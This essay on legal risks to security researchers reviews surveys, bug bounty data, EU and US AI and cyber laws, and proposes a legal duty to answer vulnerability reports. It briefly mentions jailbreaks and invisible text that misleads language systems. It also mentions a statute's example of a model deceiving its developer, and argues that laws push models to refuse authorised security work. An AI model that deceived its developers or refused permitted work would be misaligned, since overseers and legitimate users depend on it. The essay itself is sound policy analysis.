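For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues invited 1,369 people from public mailing lists about vulnerabilities to take a short survey, and 110 gave usable answers. Of these, 22% had received a legal threat over their research, and two had been defendants in court. About half had feared legal action at some point, and about a quarter of all respondents had changed or abandoned a project because of that fear.

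The survey also asked why people had decided not to study a particular product. Legal concerns were one of five possible reasons listed, to avoid leading respondents. The others included a lack of computing equipment and a product having too few users. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had stopped them. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the others.

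Respondents were describing their own motives, and their answers were sometimes inconsistent. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. The sample included only 8% of the people invited, and those with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. Still, some written comments describe specific acts. One person "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes.

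A newer survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), found more threats: about half of its 112 respondents (90 security researchers and 22 journalists) had received a legal threat. Doe and Whittaker recruited them through DataBreaches.net, social media and a newsletter between 20 December 2025 and 18 January 2026. Comparing the two surveys can't show whether threats have doubled since 2017, because the two teams found their respondents in different ways and Doe and Whittaker's sample was entirely self-selected.

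Of the respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected what they did. Both can be true because a threat usually arrives when the research is finished, so the work most at risk is the next project, and outsiders won't notice if that is dropped. The 44% figure also overstates the effect of companies' behaviour, because the question included threats from criminals, which 39 respondents had received.

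Interviews give a better idea of what happens after a threat. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight lawyers and other professionals who support researchers. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld results, while others had carried on. A few were "stockpiling" vulnerabilities they had found because they were afraid to report them. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, writes in *Above the Parapets* that three people had received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence.

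Disclose.io also concludes that stockpiling is happening "at scale", which interviews with 36 people cannot show. Park and Thomas chose interviewees for their experience of legal risk, so the study shows that these reactions occur but not how common they are. Disclose.io's archive *Research Threats*, which listed 75 confirmed cases in July 2026, cannot show how common threats are either, because nobody knows how many reports companies received without threatening anyone.

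### What researchers and companies did

Almost all of this evidence is about what people remember or believe. The 2017 study also includes an experiment that recorded behaviour, mostly by companies. Four established researchers, two at universities and two independent, asked 75 companies for permission to test a product. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded cases where a request may not have arrived or the researchers broke off the exchange. Of the remaining requests, companies granted 13 of the academics' 33 (39%) and two of the independents' 20 (10%). Most companies never answered the independents.

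The team had trouble finding researchers to send the requests. Three who had agreed to help later withdrew, and two of them feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly. That is a tiny number, but they turned down a real project that only required them to ask permission.

A stronger test would count the reports a company receives before and after it publicly threatens somebody, and compare the change with that at similar companies. None of these studies did that, though an intake provider has the data to do it.

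### Whether silence deters reports

Bug bounty hunters complain more about slow or missing replies than about legal threats. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list their problems. Thirty mentioned slow or missing replies and two mentioned legal threats. Another 159 hunters then rated 16 problems, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate a weight for each one. Poor responsiveness had the highest weight (0.130) and legal threats had the second lowest (0.028), so a hunter would rate poor responsiveness as the worse problem about 82% of the time (0.130 divided by the sum of the two weights).

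This is consistent with the surveys about threats, because bounty hunters mostly test products whose owners have invited them to, and anyone who had given up because of a lawsuit was unlikely to be in the sample. Hunters also cared about legal protection when choosing where to work. Of the 24 people interviewed, six said they would not consider a programme without a safe harbour, and four avoided companies that had sued hunters.

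A high rating for silence shows that it annoys people, but not that they stop reporting. There is little direct evidence that they do. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible bug, to avoid an argument over scope. Another said that exploiting bugs became more tempting when a programme frustrated them. Some of the problems on the list began as answers to a question about why hunters leave programmes, so silence probably does drive some hunters away, but they may move to a company that replies.

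### How little of the evidence concerns AI

None of these studies measured how AI companies treat reporters. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and told some to redact their findings, but it does not show how often this happens. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* cites a team that warned several companies that invisible changes to text could mislead their language systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

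AI researchers may be at least as cautious as other security researchers. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that Park and Thomas's interviewees named contract law as a source of risk more often than anti-hacking law. They worried mainly about terms of service, which AI companies also use to justify closing accounts. But many jailbreakers already post their findings on X, so bad treatment may lead AI researchers to publish early more often than to keep quiet.

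### What companies must now report in the EU

Vulnerability disclosure used to depend mainly on companies' goodwill (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). That began to change on 11 September 2026, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, started requiring manufacturers to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the deadlines. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

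The duty also covers products that were on sale before the law took effect, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Another firm, CMS, summarizes the law as applying to any software or hardware product and its remote data processing. The law has no exemption for AI, so it should cover coding agents and AI browsers that people install, as well as smart speakers and the servers behind them. It probably does not cover a chatbot that exists only on a company's website, like Eurostar's, because visitors do not receive a product.

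Suppose the maker of an AI browser opens a report at 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 and finds logs showing that criminals are already using the flaw. The early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 10:00 on Thursday. If the company releases a patch on 14 December, the final report is due on 28 December. If the reporter had only demonstrated the flaw on their own computer, none of these deadlines would apply. According to TechTarget, the duty excludes routine bugs and vulnerabilities that a company patches before anyone exploits them.

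Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and must fix vulnerabilities without delay. The act sets no deadline for answering the reporter.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

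The code also has an unusually specific rule on disclosure. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their models, and may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that evaluators don't use their findings to threaten anyone, but disclosure under agreed policies and timelines does not count as coercion. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is close to the clause that would have helped Pen Test Partners, but it protects only evaluators with this access, and only at companies that signed.

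### Incidents and vulnerability reports

American state laws on advanced AI also focus on incidents. The table compares these laws with the EU rules. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | What the company must report or show | Deadline | Start |
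|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities under attack and severe incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
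| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance, to an independent auditor | Every year | 2028 |

A vulnerability report describes something that could happen, whereas an incident has already happened. In California, a critical safety incident is a very serious event, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. Almost none of the reports AI companies receive describe anything like that. Even Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems would probably not qualify, because Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach the weights.

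A company can therefore obey all the state laws and still leave every report unanswered. Lovable's 57-day failure broke none of these laws because they apply to developers of the most advanced models, which Lovable is not, and because the failure caused no deaths.

California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for the public, as well as companies, to report critical safety incidents. Someone whose report a developer has ignored could use this new channel, but only if the harm already amounts to a critical safety incident.

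Audits could have a wider effect. If an Illinois developer describes its reporting channel in its published safety framework, an auditor checking compliance with the framework could ask for a sample of reports and see how long the developer took to answer them. The auditor would have less reason to look if the framework left the channel out.

### Ten state bills without a safe harbour

In August 2026 disclose.io published *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, which reviews ten bills in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten regulates security researchers or makes them liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised research that uses an advanced model.

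Companies' own safe harbours cover tests of their AI products. Disclose.io is concerned with people who use an AI model to test something else, for example to sort through the results of a scan that a client ordered.

The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. The paper argues that this duty gives developers one more reason to make their models refuse any request that looks like hacking, while most of the bills give them no reason to check first whether the user has permission. It adds that because only a handful of companies provide the leading models, their refusals affect nearly everyone who does security work with AI.

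A Michigan bill covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing criminals from hired testers. California's wording covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes a tester who directs each step but may still cover an automated agent on an authorised job. Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's law, which excludes authorised tests by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation.

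The bills concern disasters. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes near it. Disclose.io accepts this reading of the text but argues that developers will restrict any capability a model could in theory use to cause such a disaster, including many ordinary hacking skills.

That is plausible, but disclose.io itself labels it an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Somebody could test it by sending the same set of authorised security tasks to the leading models before and after a law takes effect. New York's takes effect in January, so there is still time to run the first round.

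### Ratings and the Federal Trade Commission

Outside ratings give companies another reason to care about reports, but so far these ratings measure what is easy to see. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of jailbreak bounties at seven companies also described Google's bounty for other kinds of AI abuse, Meta's bounty for privacy and security bugs, and OpenAI's unpaid early access for safety researchers. It listed "None" for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI.

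The indicator does not cover what happens after someone submits a report. Anthropic got credit for having a bounty, and would have kept that credit however long it left a researcher like Malinor waiting. A company could improve its entry by opening a bounty it had no staff to run. The share of reports answered on time would be a better indicator, but companies would have to publish it or let an auditor check it. Bug hunters already make similar judgements. Ten of those Akgul and colleagues interviewed used published reports to evaluate programmes, and some looked specifically at how well the company had handled triage.

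Regulators can demand documents that a rating organisation will never see. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

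It isn't public whether the FTC has asked about reports from outside researchers. Documents on safety incidents could easily include them, along with staff emails about whether a reporter is a nuisance or an extortionist. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include breaking the public promises in a disclosure policy. A company that promises a reply within three business days but ignores 40 of 100 reports could have trouble explaining the discrepancy.

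The FTC's 2014 settlement with Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, is a precedent from before the current AI industry. The case concerned an app that did not properly protect customers' card details. A researcher had reported the flaw through the customer service form, but because the message contained the word "password", Fandango's system replied with instructions for resetting one and marked the matter as resolved. The FTC listed the lack of an adequate process for handling security reports among the company's failings.

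### Should the law require a channel and a reply?

The best evidence for a legal duty comes from Germany. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) examined the 40 companies in the DAX, the country's main stock index. Adoption of disclosure practices rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025, while companies were preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act and another EU security law. Companies that answered a questionnaire gave legal obligations as a reason.

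The team counted ten new disclosure programmes, which would raise the number of companies with one from 20 to 30, or 75% of the sample, so the higher figure presumably includes companies that only published a contact file. Only a fifth of the companies answered the questionnaire, and the study had no comparison group in a country without such laws. Still, the increase is large. By contrast, 36% of the AI companies in the Edinburgh study still had no reporting channel in 2025.

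A law guaranteeing replies would also treat people who report flaws more equally. When companies choose whom to answer, they favour researchers with university affiliations, as the permission experiment showed, so independent researchers need the guarantee more than professors do.

One argument for voluntary practice is speed. OpenAI opened a bounty for agent hijacking within months of deciding it wanted one, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and will not apply in full until December 2027. Voluntary programmes can also accept reports of flaws that a security law does not cover, such as a hiring model marking down older applicants.

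A strict deadline for triage could also make an overloaded team close reports carelessly to avoid a fine. The German companies named a shortage of staff and the uneven quality of reports as drawbacks of running a programme. If the law applied to volunteers, curl's month without reports might have been illegal.

Mandatory reporting to governments also carries a security risk. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), published on an independent guide to the law, warns that the EU's new platform would be an extraordinary target because it will hold a constantly updated register of unfixed flaws that attackers are exploiting. The law lets national response teams delay sharing a notification in exceptional circumstances, which limits how many places hold the details. The risk is a good reason not to extend the register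 to flaws that nobody is exploiting yet. It is not a reason to let companies ignore people who report flaws, because replying to them creates no register.

A sensible law would require any company above a certain size that sells or runs an AI product to publish a contact address, have a person reply to each report within a few business days, give a reason when it rejects a report, and refrain from legal action against people who follow the company's rules. An automatic receipt would not count as a reply. The law would leave bounties, severity ratings and most repair times to the company.

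If a rule required companies to answer security reports, a researcher who got no reply could go to a regulator before the argument became personal. Under such a rule, Pen Test Partners could have forwarded its two unanswered emails to the regulator instead of looking for an executive on LinkedIn. No law, however, can stop a manager from hinting at blackmail in a private message.
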